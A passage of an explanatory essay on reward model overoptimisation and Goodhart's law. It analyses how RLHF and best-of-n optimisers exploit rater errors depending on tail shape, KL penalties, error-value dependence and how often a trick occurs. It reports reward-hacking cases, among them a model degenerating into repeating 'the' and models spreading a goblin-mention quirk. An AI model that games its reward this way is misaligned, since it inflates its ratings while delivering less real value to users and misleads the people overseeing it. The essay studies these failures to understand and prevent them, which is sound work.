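This works because the KL divergence needed to boost a rare event grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the gain grows with the size of the error. For a power law, that logarithm grows more slowly than the error. For an exponential tail, the two grow in proportion, so boosting larger, rarer errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. Theorem 2 in the same paper generalises this result by showing that, with a light-tailed distribution, a limited KL divergence permits only a limited change in the average, and the change shrinks to zero along with the divergence.

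Together these results show that a model can have arbitrarily high ratings and almost the same true value as the base model. V must be light-tailed and the errors must make the rating heavy-tailed, but neither theorem requires independence. The true value barely changes because the model has hardly changed. In the example, 99,999 out of 100,000 answers come from the same distribution as before.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the rating and the KL divergence will grow during training, in which case value may grow as well. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once the average rating is huge, an optimiser loses little by giving up ordinary quality and can use the KL divergence this frees to make its rare errors more extreme.

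They also tried this with a small language model, Pythia 1B. They used a reward model's score in place of true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later its answers contained little else, and the rating passed a billion. They had planted the error, and they note that capping the rewards would have prevented this outcome. An answer that is mostly "the" is surely worse than an ordinary one, so this error wasn't neutral, let alone independent of true value.

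One remedy is to penalise Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Rényi divergence puts more weight on outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example above, where the KL divergence was 0.00015, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average reward when the reward's tail falls like exp(−x^θ). This covers heavy tails with θ below 1, but not power laws. Limiting the rating prevents runaway error but does not guarantee any gain in value.

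With light-tailed error, by contrast, the ordinary KL penalty works remarkably well, provided the error is independent. The best trade-off, as before, multiplies each output's base probability by e^(U/τ). Because U = V + X, that factor splits in two, and the average value after optimisation is

E[V · e^(V/τ) · e^(X/τ)] / E[e^(V/τ) · e^(X/τ)].

Under independence, E[e^(X/τ)] comes out of both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains is

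E[V · e^(V/τ)] / E[e^(V/τ)],

the value you would get by optimising for V itself at the same τ. The error has no effect on it at all. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a related formula for a reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious component. There, an extra factor depends on how the spurious component varies with true acceptability, and under independence that factor is a constant.

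The cancellation requires E[e^(X/τ)] to be finite. Normal and bounded errors meet this condition at every τ, exponential errors meet it only if τ is large enough, and heavy-tailed errors never do. A consequence is Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, which shows that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, average value goes to infinity as the penalty is relaxed.

Independent error leaves value unchanged at a given penalty, but it can account for most of the movement away from the base model. In the normal example, suppose the standard deviations are 1 for V and 2 for X, and τ = 0.5. The optimised model then has an average rating of 10, made up of 2 points of value and 8 of error. Optimising V directly at the same τ also gives a value of 2, but with a KL divergence of 2 instead of 10. If V were optimised directly with a KL divergence of 10, value would reach 4.5.

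### The tails of actual reward models

Whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Errors are hard to observe, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the rewards. They reasoned that if the reward U is light-tailed, the error X almost certainly is too, because a heavy-tailed X could produce a light-tailed U only if a second heavy tail offset it.

They tested two open reward models from 2023, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with). Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. To judge how heavy the tails were, they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and used the Hill estimator, which measures how spread out the largest values are. On a heavy-tailed sample, the estimate should level off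 as you vary how many of the top values you include.

The small model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts, where the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier might indicate a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues judged the Hill estimate consistent with a light one. They gave more weight to the Llama texts because nobody starts optimising from a model that writes random tokens.

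Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. That is far less reward per unit of divergence than Theorem 1 allows. But there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and they acknowledge that a stronger search might find something worse.

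These light tails don't rule out overoptimisation, even in the models they tested. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should never cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and value depend on each other, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), a later paper, treats findings about tail shape as prone to false positives. The simulations by Gui and colleagues illustrate the risk of false negatives, since a thin power law can look harmless at every n tried so far.

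Gui and colleagues test top-rated answers without estimating the tail's shape. They take answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, rank them by reward, and check whether the highest-ranked ones are still right more often than average. On public data covering five tasks and several reward models, they found that failures at the top were rare and all occurred in code generation. This evidence is more recent than the Starling measurements and more relevant, since it directly concerns the value of top-rated answers. But it covers only 32 answers per prompt, so it can't reveal a trick that turns up once in 10,000.

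### Rating scales with a maximum

No language model's reward can be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a model that reads a limited number of tokens has a finite set of possible inputs, and so a highest possible score. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to very large values. Ratings from 1 to 10 don't meet even this looser definition. On that scale, a trick can add at most 9 points to an answer's rating, so to raise the average by 1 point it would have to appear in at least a ninth of all answers, too many for anyone to overlook.

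Capping the scale has its own drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so capped rewards give the agent no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. The cap also has to apply to each rating separately. If developers apply a bounded function only to the average rating and keep the KL penalty, all the nearly optimal models have about the base model's value, because once the average is high, little can be gained except by reducing the KL divergence.

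Even when the rating scale is capped, most top-rated outputs can be ones that tricked the rater. Suppose that one output in 10,000 tricks the rater into giving a 10, one in a million earns a 10 by being excellent, and no others get a 10. Then 99% of the top-rated outputs are tricks. If tricks occur in outputs of every quality and the average value is 5, the top-rated outputs have an average value of about 5.05. Selecting the top-rated outputs brings average value back to about where it started because tricks are more common than excellence, and this happens without any heavy tails.

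With best-of-100, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the answers is a trick, so tricks hardly matter. With best-of-10,000, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning can make tricks common with less KL divergence than best-of-10,000. If all other outputs are rated 5, tricks make up half of the optimised model's answers at τ = 0.54, where the KL divergence is 3.9. Keeping only the top 1% of outputs gives a larger KL divergence than that.

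The maximum also prevents error from being independent of value. If value uses the same scale from 1 to 10, nobody can overrate a perfect output, and only an output with a value of 1 can have an error of 9. The largest errors therefore come from the worst outputs, even when the trick that causes them doesn't lower value. A trick that raises ratings to 10 adds 8 points of error to an output of value 2 and 2 points to an output of value 8, without changing the value of either. So on a bounded scale, the claim that outputs with very high error have about average value is false, but the properties that produce those errors may still leave value unchanged.

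A tail can be defined for a bounded scale by measuring distance from the top, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) does for rewards between 0 and 1. The probability that a reward comes within g of the maximum is roughly g^(1/κ), where κ is the tail index. With κ = 0.5, one answer in 10,000 comes within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 2, one in ten does. The index measures how common rewards near the maximum are, but it does not distinguish the 99 tricks from the one excellent output.

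In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano and Ishibashi (2026) treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. The result depends on which group is more common at the very top. Incorrect answers can be more common there even when all the scores are normally distributed and correct answers score better on average, as long as the scores of incorrect answers vary enough. Suppose correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An incorrect answer is then more than 4,000 times as likely as a correct one to score above 6. Light tails don't prevent this here because the size of the scoring error depends on whether the answer is correct.

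## When error and value depend on each other

If error is independent of value, no amount of optimisation can lower average value below its starting level. Real errors probably aren't independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues warn that weakening this assumption in intuitively obvious ways often makes the resulting statement false. Some kinds of dependence let optimisation destroy value, while others make a high rating more trustworthy.

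### What "unrelated" can mean

"Unrelated" could mean that error and value are independent, that they have zero correlation, or that the error is unbiased, so that E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v. Unbiased errors may still be small at one level of value and large at another.

If errors average zero overall, independence implies unbiasedness, and unbiasedness implies zero correlation. Neither implication works in reverse.

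Even if error and true value have zero correlation, selecting for higher ratings may not keep raising value. Let true value V be normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose cautious raters mark down anything unusual, so that their error is X = 1 − V². They overrate an average output by 1 point and underrate outputs with values of 2 and −2 by 3 points each. Because the error is the same for V and −V, its correlation with V is zero, although anyone who knows V can calculate X. The rating is V + X = 1 + V − V², which peaks at 1.25 when V = 0.5. However strictly you select for high ratings, the average value of the selected outputs never exceeds 0.5, which is half a standard deviation above the average for all outputs.

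*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* says that an optimised plan can be worse than a random one even if the evaluator is unbiased, and leaves it to the reader to construct an example. Suppose half of all plans are worth 1 and half are worth −1. The rater scores good plans exactly, but scores each bad plan 5 points too high or 5 points too low with equal probability. Errors therefore average zero for both good and bad plans. Good plans are rated 1 and bad plans are rated 4 or −6, so every plan rated above 1 is bad.

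The erratic rater also shows that unbiased errors needn't be neutral, since every plan this rater overrates by 5 points has a value of −1.

### Correlation that selection creates

The correlation between error and value depends on which outputs are included, so calling them "weakly correlated" is incomplete without specifying the population. In the base model, suppose value V and error X are independent and normal, with equal spread. Their correlation is −0.47 among the top-rated half of outputs, −0.71 in the top 10% and −0.82 in the top 1%. Among outputs with the same rating U, it is −1, because X = U − V, so X falls as V rises. Statisticians call this effect of selection Berkson's paradox.

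A researcher who examines only the winners of best-of-n sampling may well find that the most overrated answers are the worst ones. This would not be evidence that the errors reduced true value, because errors that are independent of value produce the same pattern.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by contrast, keeps errors independent of value if they were independent before training, at least if training reaches the best trade-off between rating and penalty. This is because the factor e^(U/τ), which reweights the outputs, splits into one part for value and one for error. A negative correlation between value and error in the trained model's outputs is therefore better evidence that the errors already depended on value before training.

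Mixing prompts can also create a correlation. Suppose answers to an easy question have an average value of 8 and an average error of 0, while answers to a hard question have an average value of 3 and, because raters can't follow the subject, an average error of 4. Error and value are then negatively correlated across the two questions. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same question, so the usual guarantee holds if error is independent of value among the base model's outputs for each question. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* therefore analyses the effect of a spurious reward one prompt at a time.

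### A rater who judges the best plans perfectly

Thomas had suggested that optimisation might keep working if very large errors are rare enough at every level of value. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to a simple version of this suggestion that also requires unbiased errors. True value, V, is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The rater therefore judges unusually good or bad plans perfectly and ordinary ones noisily. At every level of value, the errors are unbiased and light-tailed.

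Average value appears to approach 1 as the rating threshold rises, whereas Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to 0, which would mean that optimisation gains nothing.

A remarkable plan has no error, so it can reach a high rating t only if its value is t. The probability of that falls like exp(−t²/2), much faster than the probability that an ordinary plan gets there through error. Nearly all the plans with a very high rating are therefore ordinary, and among them the weight on each value v is proportional to

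exp(−v²/2 − (t − v)²/8).

The exponent changes with v at a rate of (t − 5v)/4. When t is above 5, this rate is positive for every v from −1 to 1, so the weight is greatest at v = 1 and concentrates there as t grows.

| Rating | Average value if error were independent | Average value in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.96 |

(These are remote limits, since only about one plan in two million gets a rating of 10 or more.)

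In the counterexample, value still stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if error were independent of value. The only change was to make the rater more accurate about extreme plans. One author concluded in the forum thread that the good results for light-tailed error are fragile, because they require a rater to overrate excellent plans as much as mediocre ones. A KL penalty doesn't help. At τ = 0.5, the average value is about 0.49, compared with 2 under independent error of the same size.

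The example is also a good test of the neutrality argument, because the argument's conclusion holds exactly here. Plans with any given error have an average value of 0, but selection favours plans with values near 1, the top of the ordinary range. When errors are light-tailed, a plan with slightly more value can reach the same rating with a slightly smaller error, which is much more common. If the errors on ordinary plans were heavy-tailed, the smaller error would be hardly any more common, and the limit would be 0. So even when the largest errors are neutral on average, the tails of the error distribution determine where in the ordinary range value ends up.

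### Goodhart's law without independence

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two families of distributions in which error and value depend on each other. It examines the outputs that pass a rating threshold as that threshold rises.

| Outcome | Average value of the outputs kept | Correlation between rating and value among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
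| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below a level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined weak and strong Goodhart by the correlation alone, so their labels can conflict with those of the newer definition. For example, bounded value with independent power-law errors is strong Goodhart under their definition but weak Goodhart under the newer one. The footnote's counterexample is also weak under the newer definition.

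In the first family, V and X are jointly normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the average value of outputs rated above a large m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With c = 0, this is the formula for independent normal errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, meaning that values vary more than errors do. Then a + c is always positive, and average value grows without limit whatever the covariance. The outcome is therefore benign, even though the correlation between rating and value among the selected outputs falls to zero and the rating becomes useless for ranking them against each other.

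They conclude that with light tails, dependence between error and value doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's law. This is true of the accurate raters they assume but not of noisy ones. The table shows how much average value changes with each extra point of rating. The standard deviation of error is half that of value for the accurate rater (1 against 2) and twice that of value for the noisy rater (2 against 1).

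| Correlation of error and value | Accurate rater | Noisy rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| −0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

When the correlation between error and value is −0.5, the noisy rater's ratings are unrelated to value, and optimisation leaves value at its average. A critic of the equation U = V + X had this case of two arbitrary functions in mind. At −0.75, each additional point of rating lowers value by a quarter of a point on average, without limit, so strong Goodhart can occur even when the distributions are normal.

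Most of the accurate rater's apparent benefit from negative correlation comes from the rating scale. When errors are negatively correlated with value, the rater understates the differences between outputs, so each point of rating corresponds to more value. If you keep the top 1% of outputs by rating instead of measuring value per point, their average value is 4.8 with independent errors and 4.7 at a correlation of −0.75.

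In the second family, errors are heavy-tailed and worse outputs tend to be overrated by more. Value is never negative and averages 1. In the simplest version, an output of value v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x^k − 1)), for x above 1. Across all outputs, the probability of an error above x is 1/x^k, a power law. If errors had this distribution but were independent of value, the average value of the selected outputs would approach 1 as selection became stricter. Because they depend on value, the average instead approaches zero, the lowest possible value, which is strong Goodhart.

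The usual advice about tails is also reversed in this family. The outputs with the largest 1/N of errors have an average value of 1/N, so a thinner tail, which makes an error of 100 rarer, pairs that error with a lower value. At a threshold of 100, average value falls from about 0.0001 when k = 2 to about 0.000001 when k = 3, where the tail is thinner.

Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this family because they could solve it, and it isn't evidence that real errors look like this. But it does show that we can't predict how bad optimisation will be from the shape of the error's tail alone, which people have tried to measure in reward models. We also need to know which outputs the errors belong to.

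### Quality and appeal on one budget

According to the specialisation premise, a property with a large effect on error probably has little effect on value. Even if all such properties are harmless in themselves, they may take up room. In a plan of limited length, for example, a persuasive paragraph may replace one that would have improved the plan.

Suppose a writer spends q on quality and s on showmanship. The value of the answer is √q and its rating is √q + √s, so the error is √s. Showmanship costs half as much as quality, and the budget is

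q + s/2 = 10.

A writer who cares only about value puts the whole budget into quality and gets a value and a rating of 3.16. A writer who wants the highest rating divides the budget so that another unit would add the same amount to either term of the rating. This happens when s = 4q, which gives q = 3.3 and s = 13.3. The rating rises to 5.48 and the value falls to 1.83.

But optimisation can raise value from some starting points. A careless writer with q = 1 and s = 1 uses only 1.5 of the 10 units and produces a value of 1. Optimising for the rating takes this writer to the same final answer, which has a value of 1.83.

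The relationship between error and value again depends on the choice of population. If another writer has a budget of 40, their highest-rated answer has twice the value and twice the error. Across the finished work of many writers with different budgets, error and value would be perfectly correlated, and a reader might infer that showmanship is a sign of quality. That is true when comparing writers, but each writer gave up some quality to add showmanship.

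Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this sort in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world. More of each is always better but uses up more of a limited resource. The rating covers only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the rating ends at its minimum, because if it were any higher, lowering it would free up some of the resource to raise the rating.

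A minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so the paper also gives two conditions under which optimisation is certain to end badly. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. If both hold, value eventually drops below any given level, provided the attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to satisfy the first condition.

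Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The rating counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a value of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, value falls to 14.1.

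Here the rating leaves out diversity and well-being, so its error is minus their sum. The error can increase only if one of them gets worse, and each extra point of error takes a point off true value. For a while, gains in revenue and engagement more than make up for this loss. At the start, a small increase in revenue adds seven times as much value per unit of resource as a small increase in diversity, but this advantage disappears when all four quantities are equal.

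Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to suggest two remedies. The first is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes. If the rating weighs the other attributes correctly, the error is then constant, and any gain in the rating is an equal gain in value. They admit that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The second is for people to keep revising the rating so that it covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the system moves slowly compared with the revisions and wastes nothing.

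A commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called the main result "extremely unsurprising, and perhaps misleading". The commenter read the model as assuming that every gain on one side is a loss on another, and objected that someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason can go back to bed and be better off in every respect, and that a negotiator who prevents a war can benefit both sides. A second commenter replied that no improvement is free, if only because computation uses energy. The first answered that the second had misunderstood the objection, which was that the model has no room for efficiency gains or mutually beneficial deals.

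The objection is a fair warning but slightly too strong. The mathematics allows the world to start inside the resource limit, like the careless writer, and every attribute can then improve at once. But the limit itself is fixed in the model, so these gains eventually run out, and the theorems describe what happens afterwards. A base model's answers are probably well inside the limit, because many of them could be both more accurate and more pleasant to read. If so, the trade-off would produce the pattern that Gao and colleagues observed, in which value rises with the rating at first and falls later.

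Economists had found the same problem in employment contracts. The model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) can explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. Workers have several tasks and limited attention, so a bonus for a task that the employer can measure draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test results may get less of what the tests leave out. It might do better with a small bonus or none, which corresponds to weak optimisation pressure. But if preparing for the test also teaches the subject well, the tasks don't compete and the bonus helps with both.

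Time can be the scarce resource too. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a final goal that gives a large reward M, but each visit commits it to a very long wait in an ordinary state. The rating is correct except that it assigns a reward of M/20 to an intermediate goal that is useful only as a means. An agent that maximises its average rating goes to the intermediate goal and stays there. If M is 100 and visits to the final goal are 1,000 steps apart, pursuing the final goal yields 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal yields a rating of 5 per step but no true reward. The error is small compared with M, and waiting does no direct damage, so all the harm comes from the lost time.

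Error lowers value only if it uses up something in the output or the world that quality also needs, such as space or time. Optimisation pressure may be limited too, but it isn't a budget in this sense, because pressure that goes into independent error is wasted without lowering value.

### Plans that are harder or easier to judge

Error and value can also depend on each other because, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, the plans with the largest effects are often the hardest to judge.

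This kind of dependence can be helpful. Suppose modest plans have values with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, and both figures are ten times as large for ambitious plans. All values and errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. A plan rated 50 is almost certainly ambitious, and its value averages 10, a fifth of its rating. The fraction is the same at every rating and for any mix of modest and ambitious plans, because all such mixes belong to the elliptical family that rotatingpaguro proposed. Average value therefore keeps rising with the rating, but the risk is considerable, since about one in eight plans rated 50 has a negative value.

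The result also requires ambitious plans to be as good on average as modest ones. They may well be worse, because most large changes to a working system break something. If ambitious plans are worth 20 points less on average, those rated 50 have an average value of −6, and only those rated above 80 have a positive average value.

The post mentions an exception, which is that really good plans are sometimes easier to evaluate, as when a computer efficiently checks a formal proof. But in the footnote's counterexample, value was capped because only the best work was rated accurately. Suppose a correct formal proof is worth 10 and is rated exactly 10, while informal arguments are worth nothing and their ratings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The highest rating among a thousand informal arguments will typically be about 13, and best-of-n will choose that argument over the proof.

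The remedy is to consider whether someone has checked the proof, as well as the rating. A verified 10 is better evidence of value than an unverified 13, but a selector that uses only the ratings can't account for that. Rejecting every argument without a proof would also work, because it removes the noisy ratings, but only for problems where proofs are available.

### A rating that fails only at the top

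High overall agreement between rating and value offers little protection if the outputs where they disagree have the highest ratings. An appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates this with a model that can give three outputs. The reward for each output is 0.6 times its true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

| Output | Probability in the base model | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
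|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 over the base model's outputs. In a sample of a hundred outputs, the third would appear about twice, and the reward would correctly rank the first above the second among the rest. But the third has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability.

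At first, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes good use of this reward. As τ falls and the penalty weakens, training moves probability from the second output to the first, and only later to the third.

| τ | Share of the third output | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
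| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Acceptability ends far below its starting level, which independent errors could not have caused. Heavy tails did not contribute either, because the rewards are all between 0 and 1. The average reward does not reveal the fall in acceptability. It rises by only 0.014 between τ = 0.03 and τ = 0.005, while acceptability falls by 0.31.

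The outcome would have been neutral only if the third output had been about average in acceptability. Kwa and colleagues ask whether developers could achieve something similar by building reward models whose errors lie in directions orthogonal to human preferences, so that the errors would not make highly rewarded outputs worse. They suggest this as a topic for further research, along with the question of why outputs with large errors have low value. Orthogonal errors would prevent the failure in this example, but they could still lower value if producing them took up space or time needed to make the output good.

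## Which rating errors an optimiser finds

Which rating errors an optimiser exploits depends on how often the base model makes them, as well as on their size. An optimiser can reward only what the model produces. A trick that would earn a rating of a million has no effect if it is never sampled, while a small error in every second answer affects the result immediately. The argument for neutral errors leaves out this frequency, because it rests on the assumption that strong optimisation favours whatever inflates a rating most.

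### How many samples a trick takes

If the base model uses a trick with probability p, the chance that at least one of n answers contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Frequency of the trick in the base model | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

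As a rule of thumb, n has to reach about 1/p before the trick is likely to turn up.

Suppose one answer in 10 flatters the reader and gains 1 rating point, one in 10,000 contains a trick worth 100 points, and all answers would otherwise be rated equally. If we pick the highest-rated of n answers, we usually get flattery at n = 10. At n = 100, we get flattery 99% of the time and the trick 1% of the time. The trick becomes the usual winner only when n approaches 10,000. As n grows, selection therefore finds mild, common errors before rare, extreme ones. The neutrality argument is about the extreme ones, so it may not describe the errors found at ordinary values of n.

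This may not show in the average rating. At n = 100, the trick adds about 1 point to the average (1% of 100 points), as much as the flattery does, although 99 readers in 100 never see the trick.

KL divergence is also of little use as a warning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits Beirami and colleagues with an upper bound on the KL divergence for best-of-n. That bound rises only from 3.6 at n = 100 to 8.2 at n = 10,000, even though the larger sample brings errors a hundred times rarer within reach. Many tricks are still too improbable to appear in any practical number of samples, although a language model normally gives every possible text some probability.

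### Errors of the same size in different places

Wahi uses a small example to show how much the location of an error matters. A model has five possible outputs, and two raters score them.

| Output | Base probability | True value | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
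| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each rater's largest error is 0.9, but the first rater makes it on the rarest output and the second on the commonest. With the first rater, best-of-n gives these results:

| n | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 43% | 46% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
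| 100 | 2% | 59% | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection first finds the best output, then one with an error of 0.52, and only then the one with the largest error. With the second rater there is no good phase. Best-of-4 already returns output a 94% of the time, and average value falls from 0.31 to 0.05 while the rating rises from 0.75 to 0.89. (The overrated outputs are poor because Wahi made them so. The example isn't evidence about where real errors fall.)

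Wahi mainly compares three ways to optimise for a score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. The example represents prompt rewriting with a restricted method that can only shift probability along the list, towards a or e, by a limited amount. This restriction helps with the first rater, where the method ends at a value of 0.60 because it can't concentrate on e. With the second rater, it ends at 0.04. A limited method is safer from remote errors, but it can still exploit one that the base model makes half the time.

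A limit on KL divergence has the same weakness, because it restricts how far a model moves but not in which direction. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the rater overrates the second by 1 point. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% produces a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average error to 0.40.

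If all errors lie within a range of width M, KL divergence limits the rise in average error to M·√(KL/2). With M = 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 0.1. For best-of-100, KL divergence can be as high as 3.6, which gives a limit of about 1.34. The average error can't rise by more than 1 anyway, so this limit adds no constraint.

Wahi also reports a real case that fits the neutrality argument well. An automated process was revising the prompt of a system that finds defects and explains its findings, and a model judged the explanations. After one revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the defect-finding didn't change. The rating error was large and had no measured effect on value, though precision is only part of such a system's value. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led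 the process to delete correct compliance rules, which made the system worse.

### Training builds on what it has already sampled

Reinforcement learning carries what it learns from one prompt to the next, while best-of-n samples from the same base model every time. A trick that the base model uses once in 10,000 answers will appear about a hundred times in a training run that samples a million, and each high rating makes the trick more likely in later answers. If its probability doubled every round, most answers would contain it after 13 rounds.

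Training can also reach errors that are too rare for selection to find. Suppose a trick needs two unusual features, each of which appears independently in one answer in 10,000, so that only one answer in 100 million has both. If the first feature raises the rating by itself, training can make it common, and the second feature then completes the trick in about one answer in 10,000. If neither feature raises the rating alone, training must sample both together by luck. Errors that raise the rating a little at every step, such as sounding slightly more confident each time, are therefore much easier to reach than tricks that work only when complete.

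MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a case at OpenAI in which a mild error grew. A reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar outputs that didn't. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, developers used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. One mention of a goblin does a reader very little harm, but constant mentions presumably do more, so an error that is neutral in one answer may not stay neutral once training has spread it.

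### Errors that training ignores and errors that help it

A rare output also has less influence on training than its rating suggests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest setting the model stores one number for each output, and a higher number means a higher probability. Training changes that number at the rate

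probability of the output × (its rating − the current average rating).

An output with a top rating and a probability of one in a million therefore gets almost no push.

They use this rule to work out how different rating errors affect training. They count any gap between the rating and the true reward as an error, including underrating.

| Effect on training | Error |
|---|---|
| Harmless | A wrong rating that is still below the model's starting average, unless the output is the best one |
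| Harmless | A wrong rating for an output that the base model almost never produces |
| Helpful | A low rating for a mediocre output that is more common than the best one |
| Harmful | A higher rating for a poor output than for the best one |
| Harmful | A middling rating for a poor output that is more common than the best one |

Most of these harmless errors never attract the optimiser, so they aren't neutral in the sense of the 2023 argument, where a neutral error attracts the optimiser but leaves value unchanged.

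For rare outputs they prove a guarantee. Train one model on the flawed ratings and another on the true rewards, from the same starting point. Their output distributions stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the misrated outputs start with a total probability of at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B measures the size of the model's internal description of an output. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in 2 million for T = 1 and one in 49 billion for T = 2. The longer the training, the rarer an error must be for the guarantee to cover it. The paper also keeps all rewards between −1 and 1. Without such a cap, an error of a million points could make up for a probability of one in a million.

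The helpful class of errors is surprising. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and thousands of poor outputs with a reward of −1 share the rest. The average reward is about −0.82. Both good outputs are far above it, but the mediocre one is a hundred times as common, so its number grows 89 times as fast, and the best output's probability falls. Once the model produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average is close to 0.8, the best output is only 0.2 above it, and training nearly stops.

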